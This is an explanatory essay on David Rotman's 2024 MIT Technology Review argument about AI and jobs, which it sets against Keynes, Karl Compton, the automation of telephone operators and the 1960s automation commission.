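# David Rotman's "We've been here before": fears of AI job loss and the history of automation scares

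## What does Rotman argue about AI and jobs?

Technological unemployment is the loss of work that occurs when machines or new methods replace workers faster than the economy creates new work for them. The economist John Maynard Keynes made the phrase famous in 1930, in the first year of the Great Depression. The fear is older, and it has returned with successive waves of new machinery. Since late 2022 it has centred mainly on generative AI, software that produces text, images and computer code on request.

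In January 2024, the journalist David Rotman compared the current fear of AI job loss with an older one in *People are worried that AI will take everyone's jobs. We've been here before*, an article for MIT Technology Review. Rotman has written about technology and work for the magazine for more than a decade, and its masthead lists him as editor at large (MIT Technology Review, 2026).

Much of the disagreement over machines and jobs comes from people measuring different things. Displacement is the loss of a particular job or task to a machine, whether or not the worker finds another job. Total employment is the number of people with jobs in the economy, and it can rise even in a year of heavy displacement. If 100,000 telephone operators lose their jobs while 150,000 other people find work in radio factories, total employment rises by 50,000, even though many of the operators may still be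 out of work.

Productivity is output per hour of work. It doubles if a machine lets half the staff make the same goods, or if a tool lets the whole staff make twice as much. The second case is augmentation, which means using a technology to extend what workers can do instead of replacing them. The productivity figures are the same in both cases, even though half the staff lose their jobs in the first.

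### The 2024 article

Rotman opens in 1938, when US unemployment was around 20% and new machinery was changing factories and farms. Mechanical switching was eliminating the job of local telephone operator, which had been one of the most common for young American women earlier in the century. That December, Karl Compton, a physicist and the president of MIT, published an essay on what he called the "Bogey of Technological Unemployment" in the magazine that published Rotman's article.

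Rotman mainly takes from Compton a distinction between total employment and the displacement of particular workers. Compton concluded that for "industry as a whole", "technological unemployment is a myth", because technology had created new industries and had lowered prices until far more people could afford the goods. But for some workers and communities, Compton added, it could be "a very serious social problem", as when a town's mill shuts or a newer method makes a craft obsolete. Both claims can be true because technology can displace some workers without reducing total employment.

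Turning to the recent past, Rotman writes that industrial robots had eliminated many well-paying manufacturing jobs in places like the Rust Belt, the old industrial region of the American Midwest and Northeast. AI and other digital technologies were threatening clerical and office jobs, and people feared that truck drivers would lose their jobs too. He quotes Barack Obama's farewell speech of January 2017, in which Obama spoke of automation making "a lot of good middle-class jobs obsolete". By then, Rotman writes, "it was clear that Compton's optimism needed to be rethought."

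Rotman's extreme case is Elon Musk, who in late 2023 told Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, that there would come a time when "no job is needed". He said an AI "magic genie" would do whatever people wanted, and everyone would enjoy a "universal high income". Rotman notes that this echoes Compton, who asked in 1938 whether machines were the genii that would "supply every need and desire of man". Rotman has little patience with such talk. *People are worried that AI will take everyone's jobs* (Williams, 2024), the issue of the magazine's newsletter that announced the article, includes a summary under Rotman's name. It ends with the advice to meet worries about jobs with an understanding of economics, "rather than conjuring up genies and monsters".

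A 2023 commentary in Project Syndicate was blunter. It traced the fear of mass unemployment to a zero-sum picture of the economy, in which any job taken over by a machine is lost for good. It called the odds of an AI "jobs apocalypse" over the next several decades "vanishingly small" and noted that Musk had given no date.

The complaint about the missing date is fair, since nobody can check a forecast without one. Musk's logic is harder to dismiss. Compton was optimistic because new industries need workers, but a machine that could do every job could also do the jobs in those industries. No earlier machine came close to that, so the history of looms, tractors and telephone switches gives little guidance on how such a machine would affect employment. That history is much more relevant to machines that do only some jobs, which are the kind Rotman is writing about.

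Rotman cites a calculation by the MIT economist David Autor and his collaborators that 60% of employment in 2018 was in types of jobs that did not exist before 1940. But he calls the number of jobs AI will create a "critical wild card" and says that estimating it is notoriously difficult.

### "He's still right"

Above all this stands a subheading that says Compton argued in 1938 that technical progress didn't mean fewer jobs, and adds: "He's still right." A reader who goes on to the sentence about rethinking Compton's optimism may wonder which of the two Rotman believes. (Editors often write subheadings, so the flat verdict may not be his wording.)

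The two are compatible if each concerns a different half of Compton's essay. Rotman's reasons for rethinking all concern particular places and kinds of work, namely the Rust Belt, well-paid factory jobs and office clerks. Obama's complaint was that good jobs were becoming obsolete, which is different from there being fewer jobs. A country can replace steelworkers with warehouse staff one for one without changing total employment. On that reading, Compton is still right about the total, but the comfort people took from it is no longer justified.

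So the subheading is defensible, but it covers only the optimistic half of the argument. Someone who reads only the subheading will be reassured about their own job, and neither Compton nor Rotman offers that reassurance. The word "still" also applies only to the record up to January 2024, when generative AI had been in wide use for little more than a year.

### From 2013 to 2025

Eleven years earlier, in June 2013, Rotman had written an article for the magazine with a very different headline, *How Technology Is Destroying Jobs*. It centred on Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, two MIT researchers who blamed computers for much of the weak job growth of the previous ten to fifteen years. Their main evidence was a chart of productivity and total employment in the United States. For decades after the Second World War, the two rose together. From about 2000, productivity kept climbing while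 employment flattened, and by 2011 there was a wide gap between them. They called this divergence the "great decoupling".

If the lines had kept separating, Compton would have been wrong on his strongest point, because the chart covered the whole economy rather than mill towns. But Rotman also included the views of doubters. Autor agreed that something had changed around 2000 but said that no one knew the cause. Lawrence Katz, a Harvard economist who studies the long history of work, saw no lasting trend towards fewer jobs, though he did not rule out that digital technology might be different. Their caution was reasonable, because the chart could not show what had caused the gap. The same years brought two recessions and a surge of imports from China, either of which could have held down employment even if computers had no effect.

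American payrolls grew by roughly 20 million between mid-2013 and the start of 2024, which counts against the decoupling, at least as a forecast about the number of jobs. Recovery from the recession and a growing population account for much of the increase, so it doesn't prove that technology creates jobs. But it is hard to square with the idea that computers had permanently broken the link between economic growth and employment.

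Rotman also changed his mind less than it appears from the headlines. The 2013 headline was more alarming than his reporting, and the article he wrote in 2024 was less reassuring than its subheading. But what he worried about did change, as became clear in his exchange of letters with the Financial Times columnist Richard Waters in December 2025.

Waters and Rotman (2025), in *The State of AI*, mostly discussed productivity. Waters was the more hopeful, suggesting that AI might be going through the same delay as computers, which businesses had bought for years before the gains showed in the national figures in the mid-1990s. American productivity growth had passed 2% in 2024, after more than 15 years at 1% to 1.5%. Waters admitted that nobody could say how much of the rebound was due to AI or how long it would last.

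Rotman described Brynjolfsson's prediction that AI will follow a "J curve", in which productivity stalls or even dips at first, while companies invest heavily in the technology and reorganise around it, and then climbs steeply. Rotman was less inclined to wait for that climb. He pointed out that smartphones, social media, Slack and Uber had all arrived since the mid-2000s, yet productivity growth had stayed dismal.

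Rotman leaned instead towards the view of Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist and 2024 Nobel laureate, who expects the gains from generative AI to be smaller and slower than enthusiasts think. On this view, the largest parts of the economy lack useful AI products. Rotman imagined, for example, a factory worker photographing a fault and asking an AI agent for advice. The big AI companies, he wrote, "aren't really interested in solving such mundane tasks", and models trained mostly on the internet are not much help with them.

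Acemoglu made the case again in a July 2026 essay, which appeared in Chinese translation in Huxiu's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026). He expects AI to be able to take over less than 5% of work completely in the next ten years. As a caution, he cites the speech recognition program Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which reached 95% accuracy in 1997 but brought consumers almost no benefit for two decades because of corporate takeovers, a misjudged market and poor compatibility with other software. The example shows that a working technology can go unused for a long time. It is weaker support for any particular figure, because one product's bad luck is poor evidence of how fast a far more general technology will spread.

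Some of Rotman's evidence is out of date too. Waters had cited an MIT study in which 95% of generative AI projects produced zero return, and Rotman found the number "telling". Both men were writing about the AI of 2025. Systems in late 2026 can do much more, so the returns on early projects are a poor guide to what companies can get from AI now.

The worry about layoffs has held up better. By 2025 some companies had named AI as the reason for large job cuts, and Rotman suspected "a short-term cost-saving scheme". He offered this as a worry, without figures. It differs from the fear he reported in 2013, that productivity was growing without adding jobs. It also matters for the argument he had borrowed from Compton, that machines destroy some jobs but create others by making goods cheaper and starting new industries. If a company cuts staff and output per hour barely improves, jobs are lost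 without the gains that would create new ones.

### Is AI's effect on work a choice?

In answer to Waters, Rotman wrote that it is "more useful" to ask how developers can train AI to give nurses, teachers and factory workers more capabilities. On this view, people decide how AI affects work. Many economists now talk this way. In February 2026, Autor, Acemoglu and their colleague Simon Johnson argued for what they call pro-worker AI, which they define as "technologies that make human skills and expertise more valuable" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker*, 2026). According to MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI, explained*, the benefits depend on managers designing and deploying AI to support human judgment.

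Augmentation is possible, but that doesn't make it likely, as its more careful advocates acknowledge. In *How AI Could Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, Autor describes his thesis as "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible". Whether augmentation happens depends on who makes the choice and what they stand to gain.

Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, argues that firms will hand work to AI when it is cheaper than a person, and that an impressive demonstration is not enough. To use invented figures, if a clerk costs a firm $50,000 a year and software that does exactly the same work costs $45,000, the firm saves $5,000 a year by buying the software. If the clerk walks into an equally good job the next day, the economy gains too, because the old work still gets done and the clerk does new work as well. If the clerk is out of work for a year,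 the clerk loses $50,000, but the firm has no reason to weigh that loss because it doesn't appear in the firm's accounts.

Taxes can push the firm further towards automation. If the firm also owes a $4,000 payroll tax on the clerk's wage, and the software now costs $52,000, it still saves $2,000 by switching, even though the software costs more than the clerk was paid. *How is new technology changing job design*, published by *IZA World of Labor*, a reference site for labour economists, lists the danger that market and tax incentives may push firms towards too much automation. The first policy on Acemoglu's list, according to Huxiu, is to tax labour and capital at the same rate, which would remove this tax incentive.

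Employers can also choose only among the products that exist. A hospital manager cannot buy a diagnostic aid for nurses if nobody has built one. Acemoglu gives several reasons why developers favour automation. The large technology companies already make their money from software and advertising, and their hold on the market keeps out newcomers with other ideas. Many in the industry are fixed on building superhuman machines, and its leaders tend to underrate human skill. He wants governments to subsidise demonstration projects for tools such as software that warns teachers where a pupil is likely to struggle. Developers and legislators therefore make much of the choice, and employers may have little say in it.

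Rotman argues that replacing workers with AI is less profitable than using it to help them do more. Brynjolfsson and Acemoglu disagree about how much AI will increase growth, but he reports that they agree the real boost comes from creating new types of jobs and augmenting workers, not from cutting jobs to save money. Simple arithmetic supports this view. A firm that replaces a clerk who costs $50,000 a year can never save more than that, even if the software is free, but its gain from a tool that lets the clerk do something the firm could not sell before isn't limited to that amount.

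This is persuasive as a claim about the economy over the long run, but less so as a prediction of what firms will do. A firm that cuts a job saves the salary this year, while the new service may take years to develop, it may fail, and competitors can copy it if it succeeds. Waters, the optimist of the pair, conceded that companies seem to make cutting costs "the first order of business" whenever a new technology arrives.

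Augmentation does not protect every job either. Conversable Economist contrasts switchboard operators, whom machines replaced outright, with its author's own experience of the internet. He can now look up a cited article from his desk instead of walking to the library stacks, so he checks many more of them. Ten bookkeepers whose new software doubles their speed will all keep their jobs if clients want twice as much bookkeeping at the lower price, but five can do the work if clients want only as much as before.

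## Did the machines of the 1930s destroy more jobs than they created?

Over the long run, the machines of the 1930s almost certainly did not destroy more jobs than they created. About 47 million Americans had jobs in 1940 and about 156 million in 2018, a rise from roughly 36% of the population to 48%. But nobody in the 1930s could foresee this, and the totals don't show what happened to the workers whom machines replaced. Keynes and Compton were both optimistic about machinery at the time, for quite different reasons.

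### Keynes's "new disease"

Keynes first gave *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) as a talk in 1928 and expanded it into a lecture in June 1930, after the Depression had begun. He told his readers that they were suffering from growing pains, "not from the rheumatics of old age". American factory output per head had risen by 40% between 1919 and 1925. He thought that within his own lifetime people might be able to do all the work of farming, mining and manufacturing with a quarter of the usual effort.

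Keynes then wrote the line that people still quote, "We are being afflicted with a new disease", by which he meant technological unemployment. His next paragraph begins, "But this is only a temporary phase of maladjustment." Quoting only the first line makes Keynes, who was optimistic, seem to predict mass unemployment.

The first line alone also suggests that Keynes blamed machines for the slump. Skidelsky (2012), in *Labour's Paradise Lost*, points out that Keynes distinguished technological unemployment from the unemployment that slumps cause, which became the subject of his *General Theory* in 1936. Even in the 1930 essay, he blamed part of the trouble on a banking system that had kept interest rates too high.

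Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. Ordinary growth rates can produce such a rise because each year's growth builds on the last. An income that grows by 2% a year is about 7.2 times as large after a century. (Keynes applied the 2% to capital, meaning buildings and equipment, but the calculation is the same for income.) A fourfold rise needs only 1.4% a year, and an eightfold rise needs 2.1%. With a few years still to go, output per person is roughly seven times its 1930 level in the United States and roughly five times in Britain, so this forecast has held.

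Keynes's other forecast failed. He imagined that "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week" would be enough to satisfy most people's need for something to do, but American employees now average about 34 hours. Hours had already fallen a long way by the time he wrote, and they have fallen much more slowly since. In a 1933 article excerpted as *The End of Drudgery* (2015), the MIT engineer Dugald Jackson credited machinery with helping to cut the factory week from 84 or even 90 hours to between 40 and 48. A 2024 commentary in Project Syndicate calls Keynes's prediction "far off the mark", which is fair about leisure but too harsh about income.

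Keynes himself gave a possible reason for the failure. He thought people might soon satisfy the needs they feel regardless of what their neighbours have. But they feel other needs only because they want to be above their neighbours, and those, he wrote, "may indeed be insatiable". He seems to have underestimated how much more people would want to buy, whether to impress their neighbours or because new things were worth having.

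The word "temporary" offers limited comfort, because Keynes expected the need for work to shrink. He did not expect every displaced worker to find another full-time job, and he wanted people to share the work that was left. He worried more about how they would fill their free time, and feared a general "nervous breakdown". Instead, people kept buying more and working most of the week, which is much closer to what Compton described.

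### Compton's argument, step by step

Compton trusted new industries and lower prices to make up for lost jobs, and an invented example shows how they are supposed to do so. A factory pays 100 people $1,000 a year each to make 1,000 radios. If wages are its only cost, it can sell each radio for $100. It then installs machines that let 50 people make the same number. The machines cost $10,000 a year, which pays the wages of ten people who build and repair them. Each radio now costs $60 to make, and competition lowers the price to $60.

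Fifty people have lost their jobs, but the buyers of the radios have $40,000 left over. If they spend it on other things, and all of it ends up as wages of $1,000 a year, it pays for 40 jobs. The ten people who look after the machines bring the total to 50, so employment is back where it started. The buyers have everything they had before plus $40,000 worth of other goods.

New industries matter because they give people something to spend the $40,000 on. If the lower price also attracts families who couldn't afford a radio before, more of the new jobs will be at the radio factory and fewer elsewhere.

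The example also shows where the argument can fail. If the factory faces no competition and keeps the price at $100, the $40,000 becomes profit, and the effect on jobs depends on what the owners do with it. If buyers fear losing their own jobs and hold the money as cash, the 40 jobs are never created.

Even when all the money is spent, the 50 new jobs may not go to the 50 people who lost the old ones. This is why Compton made an exception for the closed mill and the obsolete craft. The new jobs may be in another state, or in a factory next door where the craftsman can offer only unskilled labour.

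### Machines or weak demand?

People in the 1930s had reason to suspect that machines were eliminating jobs. In a study for the Russell Sage Foundation, Mary Fledderus and Mary van Kleeck described how production recovered faster than employment between 1933 and 1937 because many industries needed fewer workers to make the same output. People increasingly heard the phrase "technological unemployment." Employment fell again in 1938, the year of Compton's essay.

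The unemployment rate for 1938 depends on how one counts people on work relief, the government schemes that paid the unemployed to build roads, schools and parks. The economist Stanley Lebergott counted them as unemployed, which gives a rate of about 19%. Michael Darby later counted them as employed and got about 12.5%. Darby's figure is the better guide to how many people had no wage, but Lebergott's is more relevant to Compton's claim, because a relief job is not evidence that industry had found a new use for the worker's labour.

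Most economists blame the Depression on weak aggregate demand (too little total spending), not on machinery. Labour-saving machines let a country make the same output with fewer people, so if they had been the main cause, output should have held up while jobs disappeared. But American output fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933. Unemployment then dropped below 2% during the Second World War, when the government was spending enormous sums. Conscription accounts for part of that drop, but unemployment was still only about 4% in 1947 and 1948, when most of the soldiers had come home and the machines were still in use.

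But machinery did make the recovery harder. If output per hour rises by 10% and output only returns to its old level, employers need about 9% fewer hours of work than before. American output had returned to its 1929 level by 1937, yet unemployment was still about 14% by Lebergott's estimate. Spending had to grow well past its old level to bring everyone back to work, and it didn't grow that much in the 1930s.

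### What happened to the telephone operators

We cannot separate the effects of machines from those of the slump using national figures. It is easier with a machine that arrived in some places and not in others, such as the dial telephone. Before the dial, an operator connected each local call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. The dial let callers connect calls themselves, because each turn sent electrical pulses that set switches at the telephone exchange. AT&T, which dominated the American telephone business, began installing the system around 1919. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, but the changeover took only a few minutes.

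In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used the uneven timing of the switch to dial. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross dated changeovers across the country from AT&T's records and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They used the censuses of 1910 to 1940 to compare 261 cities that had switched with nearly 2,600 that had not, leaving out the largest cities because they switched gradually. They also controlled for population, since bigger places tended to switch first.

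The number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80% as soon as a city switched. The lost jobs were nearly 2% of all the jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group from which AT&T recruited almost all its operators. The switch also closed off a first job to many more women, because up to 40% of operators had left each year and been replaced.

All this doesn't show up in the national number of operators at telephone companies, which rose from about 135,000 in 1920 to about 153,000 in 1940 because the network kept growing and long-distance calls still needed a person. But the share who were young, white, American-born women fell from 69% to 28%.

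To find out what happened to women who were already operators, Feigenbaum and Gross had to follow them from one census to the next, which was difficult because most women changed their surnames when they married. Using family trees that people had built on a genealogy website, they traced more than 27,000 operators over ten years and compared them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

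Operators whose city had switched were about 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later, which cut the usual rate of staying in the job by about a third. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among women of all ages who still had jobs, those from cities that had switched were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

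These effects may understate the harm, because many young operators would have left work within ten years anyway, usually to marry, and a census every ten years misses a woman who spent a year looking for work and then found some. Feigenbaum and Gross cite an official survey from 1933 that recorded some of this short-term unemployment. Of 78 operators who had lost their jobs, 18 were back with the telephone company a year later and 33 had found work elsewhere, but many had been unemployed in between, and many were earning less.

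Young women who entered the labour market after the switch did much better. Feigenbaum and Gross detected no fall in their employment rate, though the margin of error is too wide to firmly rule out a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs. Among those with jobs, the share working as operators dropped by about 1.5 percentage points, while the share working as typists and secretaries rose by about 0.5 points and the share in restaurants by about 0.8. The secretarial jobs paid about as well as operator jobs, but the restaurant jobs, which went mostly to the youngest, paid less.

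So the operators' history matches both parts of Compton's claim, but not his explanation. Telephone companies usually raised their rates after the switch, so lower prices did not widen the market or leave customers with more money to spend. Feigenbaum and Gross think other employers found uses for the young women the telephone companies no longer hired. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. For example, a doctor might hire a stenographer to write up patients' notes. The evidence is indirect, since it rests partly on ruling out other explanations, but it suggests that existing industries, and not only new ones, can create new jobs.

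In the cities where the Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after the switch, as the demand explanation would predict. Doctors who are losing patients, for example, don't hire stenographers.

The country also had a long time to adjust. Each city lost its operators' jobs suddenly, but AT&T took until 1978 to convert its whole network. In a separate paper, Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the delay to how much of the company's other work depended on the operators and to automatic switching being profitable only in larger markets. Adjusting would have been much harder if every city had lost 2% of young women's jobs in the same year.

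### New work since 1940

Evidence from one occupation can't show what happened to total employment. Rotman's 60% figure for new kinds of jobs covers the whole economy and comes from *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024).

Autor and colleagues identified new job titles using the reference books that US Census Bureau staff use to classify the jobs people write on the census form. Each edition lists about 30,000 titles. When clerks keep finding a title that doesn't fit anything on the list, their managers decide whether to add it. "Airplane designer" was added in 1950, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010. The researchers compared each edition with the previous one and excluded titles that only reworded existing ones. For instance, they did not count "software applications developer" because "software developer" was already listed.

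The 60% is an estimate, because the Bureau does not record how many people hold each title. If 40 of the 100 titles in an occupation were new and a million people worked in it, the method would put 400,000 of them in new work. That figure would be too high if new titles tend to have fewer people than old ones. Autor and colleagues could check the method for 1940 against individual census returns. Occupations with more new titles did have more people in new work, but the increase was less than one for one, so the true share may be lower than 60%.

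Some of these jobs also existed before the Bureau listed them as new. People served wine in restaurants long before 2010, but too few of them called themselves sommeliers for the Bureau to list the title. Because the Bureau rarely deletes titles that have died out, the lists can't show how much old work disappeared, or whether machines created more jobs than they destroyed. They do show that the range of paid work kept growing, as Compton's argument requires.

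The figure gives even less support to the idea that displaced workers moved into the new jobs. It compares lists of job titles from 1940 and 2018, a gap longer than a working life, and does not track individual workers. A weaver who lost his job in 1940 might never have worked again while other people filled all the new jobs, and the figure would still be 60%.

Many displaced workers would probably have struggled to get new kinds of work, judging by who did it. Autor and colleagues found that in 1940, people with some secondary education were more likely to be in new work than those who had left school before ninth grade, even within the same occupation. People in new work also earned about 6% more than similar people in older kinds of work. Until 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paying factory and office jobs, so a displaced factory worker had at least some chance of getting it.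 Since then, most of it has been in well-paid professions or, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. For people without a college education, the new jobs have mostly been in personal and health services.

Autor and colleagues also tried to measure whether the technology itself had changed. They compared the wording of American patents from 1920 to 2018 with descriptions of jobs. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks that workers perform, as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produces, and as both if it matched both. A 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine matched the work of mail handlers, so it counted as automation. A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails, which gave nail technicians something more to sell, counted as augmentation.

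Employment grew faster in occupations with more augmentation patents and more slowly in those with more automation patents. New job titles were also associated with augmentation, but not with automation. This is a problem for any simple version of Compton's argument, because a machine that takes over a task does not usually bring new work to the same occupation, so the new work has to come from elsewhere.

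The balance also seems to have worsened after 1980. Autor and colleagues estimate that 10% more exposure to automation patents reduced an occupation's employment growth by about 0.3% a decade between 1940 and 1980, and by about 0.5% a decade afterwards. The gain from the same increase in augmentation fell from about 0.5% to about 0.3%. The estimates for the earlier period are so imprecise that automation's true effect then could have been zero or as large as it was later. The researchers also consider their measures too new for firm conclusions about the trend.

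## How did the automation scare of the 1960s begin and end?

The fear of technological unemployment faded while jobs were plentiful during and after the Second World War. It returned in the late 1950s, when unemployment rose in each recession and never fell all the way back. The rate was 2.9% in 1953. It fell only to about 5% after the 1958 recession, and by May 1961, just after the 1960–61 recession, it had reached 7.1%.

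### Why people blamed automation

Factories were buying machine tools that followed instructions on punched tape, and offices were buying computers. By 1963 the United States had about 20,000 computers. In *Confronting Automation*, McGee describes an "automation panic" in which people feared that machines would replace assembly workers, secretaries and even managers.

Time magazine published "The Automation Jobless" in February 1961, when 5.4 million Americans were out of work. According to the excerpts in Conversable Economist, many labour experts put much of the blame on automation, though nobody had separated the jobs lost to machines from those lost to the recession. Some worried more about jobs that would never be created. Compton had counted on new industries to provide jobs, but those of 1961 seemed to have few openings for unskilled workers.

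In the May 1961 speech to Congress in which he proposed landing a man on the Moon, President John F. Kennedy also asked for a programme to retrain several hundred thousand workers over four years. Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act in 1962.

The programme started small. *Automation and the State*, by the economist Ben Seligman, described its early results in Commentary in 1964. Officials reported that 88% of people who finished their courses got jobs. But of the 65,000 people enrolled, only 27,500 received training in 1963, and only 17,000 of those used it. Some of the others may still have been waiting for a course or taking one. Administrators wanted good results, so they set high admission standards and favoured younger people. More than a quarter of the unemployed were over 45, but only a tenth of the training programmes included anyone of that age.

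In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a far more alarming analysis. Its signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and Seligman. W. H. Ferry of the Fund for the Republic, the science writer Gerard Piel and the economist Robert Theobald had prepared the text, according to Dissent's *The Triple Revolution*.

Two of the three revolutions were nuclear weapons and the worldwide demand for human rights. The committee was most concerned with the other, "cybernation", its term for the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. It expected this to bring almost unlimited production with "progressively less human labor". Most people can buy goods only because they earn wages. If machines take their jobs, they buy less, so firms produce less and other workers lose their jobs too, which could leave the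 country with both idle factories and poor families. The committee proposed guaranteeing every family an adequate income, whether or not anyone in it had a job.

As evidence, the committee pointed out that output per hour had risen by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, while unemployment stayed at or above 5.5%. It estimated that over 8 million people wanted work, twice the official figure, which left out many who had given up looking. Of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962, private industry had created only about 200,000 "through its own efforts".

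These figures show a weak labour market, but not that machines caused it. Output per hour often rises quickly after a recession, when firms put idle equipment back into use, and private firms hire few people when spending is low. The 200,000 figure also leaves out part-time jobs, jobs at nonprofits and jobs that depended on government orders.

Congress created a government commission on automation later that year, but not because of the memorandum. Johnson had already asked for one, as the White House pointed out in its reply to the committee.

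### Skills or spending?

Economists disagreed about why so many people were out of work. The structural view was that automation had changed the skills employers needed, so the unemployed were not qualified for the available jobs. The aggregate demand view was that total spending was too low, and that most of the unemployed would find work if it rose.

Seligman argued for the structural view, though he accepted that weak demand explained some of the unemployment. Machines had displaced workers largely in mature industries such as cars, steel, food processing and clothing, and he doubted that these industries could sell enough extra goods to rehire them. Meanwhile, Washington had several hundred vacancies in the printing trades and no one to fill them. A tax cut gives people more to spend, but it doesn't train displaced workers for jobs like these. Seligman compared using one against hard-core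 unemployment to "trying to light a match to Antarctica". He didn't think retraining would be enough either, and he also wanted a large public works programme and an income for people unlikely ever to work again.

His example was the car maker Studebaker, which closed its operations in South Bend, Indiana, in December 1963 with one week's notice. Seven thousand people lost their jobs, more than 7% of the city's workforce. If Americans had then bought more cars, Detroit would have hired more workers, but that would have done little for a 55-year-old in South Bend with a house to sell.

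Robert Solow, an MIT economist, had answered the fear of mass unemployment two years earlier, in a July 1962 essay called "Problems That Don't Worry Me". The magazine that had published Compton's essay also published Solow's, and reprinted an excerpt as *52 Years Ago* (2014). Solow argued that even if automation really was a second industrial revolution, there would be work for everyone as long as people wanted more goods and were willing to work for them.

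But Solow also rejected the view that such changes go smoothly. A worker who has spent a lifetime building a skill may suffer "a sudden capital loss" when it becomes obsolete, much as an investor does when a share price collapses. He thought society should bear part of that loss, through retraining or the tax system. A firm that loses money can often set the loss against its profits from earlier years and get back some of the tax it paid. Solow suggested that workers might get something similar. If a typesetter's wage fell from $7,000 a year to $4,000, for example, the government might refund some of the tax he had paid on his old wage.

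Solow's argument shows that there will always be something useful for people to do, but not that anyone will pay them to do it. Unemployed people also want goods, but they can't afford them. That is why supporters of the demand view wanted the government to keep total spending high.

If automation was making certain workers unemployable, as the structural view held, unemployment should have become more concentrated in certain regions and occupations during the 1950s. Solow examined this in a series of lectures in 1964, and the sociologist Daniel Bell summarised the results in an August 1965 essay in The New York Review of Books. Regional differences in unemployment had not widened between 1950 and 1960, and the pattern across occupations and industries had not changed either.

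Bell also discussed a claim by union economists that the car industry had made as many cars in 1963 as in 1955 with 17% fewer workers. This is weaker evidence that automation destroys jobs than it sounds, because it means that output per worker rose by about 20% in eight years, or 2.4% a year, which was ordinary for American manufacturing. The industry was unusual in that its output had not grown. Automation did much less harm where output was growing. A survey of 1.3 million federal employees found that computers had displaced 1,628 of them in three years, and that no more than 2% of those had lost their jobs.

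Bell pointed out that the structural view had supporters on both the right and the left. Some conservatives liked it because, if the unemployed only needed training, the government had no reason to run a deficit. Radicals liked it because it implied that the economy needed much more drastic change than a tax cut.

### What the 1964 commission found

Congress first tried raising demand as a remedy, with a large tax cut in February 1964. In August it created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which published its report, *Technology and the American Economy*, in February 1966. Congress had asked the commission to assess the pace of technological change, predict which workers it would displace over the next ten years, identify public needs that new technology could meet, and recommend what government should do.

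Johnson appointed 14 members, including Solow and Bell. The chairman was Howard Bowen, an economist and university president. Walter Reuther of the United Automobile Workers was one of three union leaders. The business members included Edwin Land of Polaroid and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM, who took no part in recommendations about computers because his company sold them. Another member, Whitney Young, led the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation.

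The commission concluded that aggregate demand, or total spending, mainly determined how many people were unemployed and for how long. Machines helped to determine which people lost their jobs, but in the commission's best-known phrase, technology "eliminates jobs, not work". To keep unemployment from rising, output had to grow about as fast as productivity and the labour force combined, less any fall in working hours.

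The commission's figures show how unemployment could rise even while output grew. Suppose that 100,000 people want to work and 96,000 of them have jobs, so unemployment is 4%, as it was when the commission finished its report. The commission expected the labour force to grow by 1.9% a year, so a year later 101,900 people want to work. It also expected output per hour to rise by 2.8% a year, but average hours had been falling by about 0.3% a year, so each worker produces about 2.5% more. If total output grows by 3.5%, employers need only about 1% more workers, or roughly 96,950. That leaves 4,950 people out of work, an unemployment rate of 4.9%. Output would have to grow by about 4.4% to keep unemployment at 4%, and the American economy had seldom grown faster than 3.5% a year for long.

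The same reasoning explains why unemployment rose in the 1950s. Output grew by 2.4% a year between 1953 and 1960, and the commission calculated that another 0.4% a year would have kept unemployment from rising. Over seven years, that shortfall adds up to nearly 3% of the labour force, about as much as unemployment rose.

Both sides accepted this arithmetic, so it could not settle the dispute. Seligman had made a similar calculation in 1964, and the Triple Revolution committee had estimated that output needed to grow by $30 billion a year to hold unemployment steady. Seligman and the committee doubted that the government could raise growth enough by spending more, or that firms would then hire the people who most needed work.

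The tax cut helped resolve both doubts. Unemployment fell from 5.4% in early 1964 to 4% two years later, and it fell most for the people who, under the structural view, had little chance of finding work. During 1965, according to the commission, the rate fell from 7.6% to 5.9% for workers with eight years of schooling or less, from 4.8% to 4.1% for those with only a high school diploma, and from 1.5% to 1.4% for college graduates.

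The commission explained this by comparing the labour market to a queue, with the workers employers most want at the front. If ten people are waiting for eight jobs, training the last person may move her ahead of someone else, but two people will still not have a job. If employers need ten workers, they hire the last person too, and often train her themselves.

The economist Wassily Leontief thought the commission had missed the deeper problem. In a December 1966 review in The New York Review of Books, he imagined a commission of horses meeting in 1907. The number of working horses in America had long been rising, so the horses might have projected further growth and recommended enough government spending to keep them all employed. Then cars, trucks and tractors took over their work, and no amount of spending could have saved their jobs.

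Leontief's fable shows a limit to the demand view, because higher spending creates jobs for people only if they can do some tasks better or more cheaply than machines. But in the 1960s there were plenty of such tasks. Bell cited a Labor Department study of 36 large industries, which found that only 14 could use computers to control production in the next decade, and eight of those were already highly mechanised.

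### The proposals and the dissents

The commission made ambitious proposals despite its calm diagnosis. It thought that if government relied on spending alone, prices would start rising before the people last in line for jobs were hired. So it wanted government to act as "an employer of last resort", starting with about 500,000 public service jobs in places such as hospitals, schools and parks, at a cost of $2 billion.

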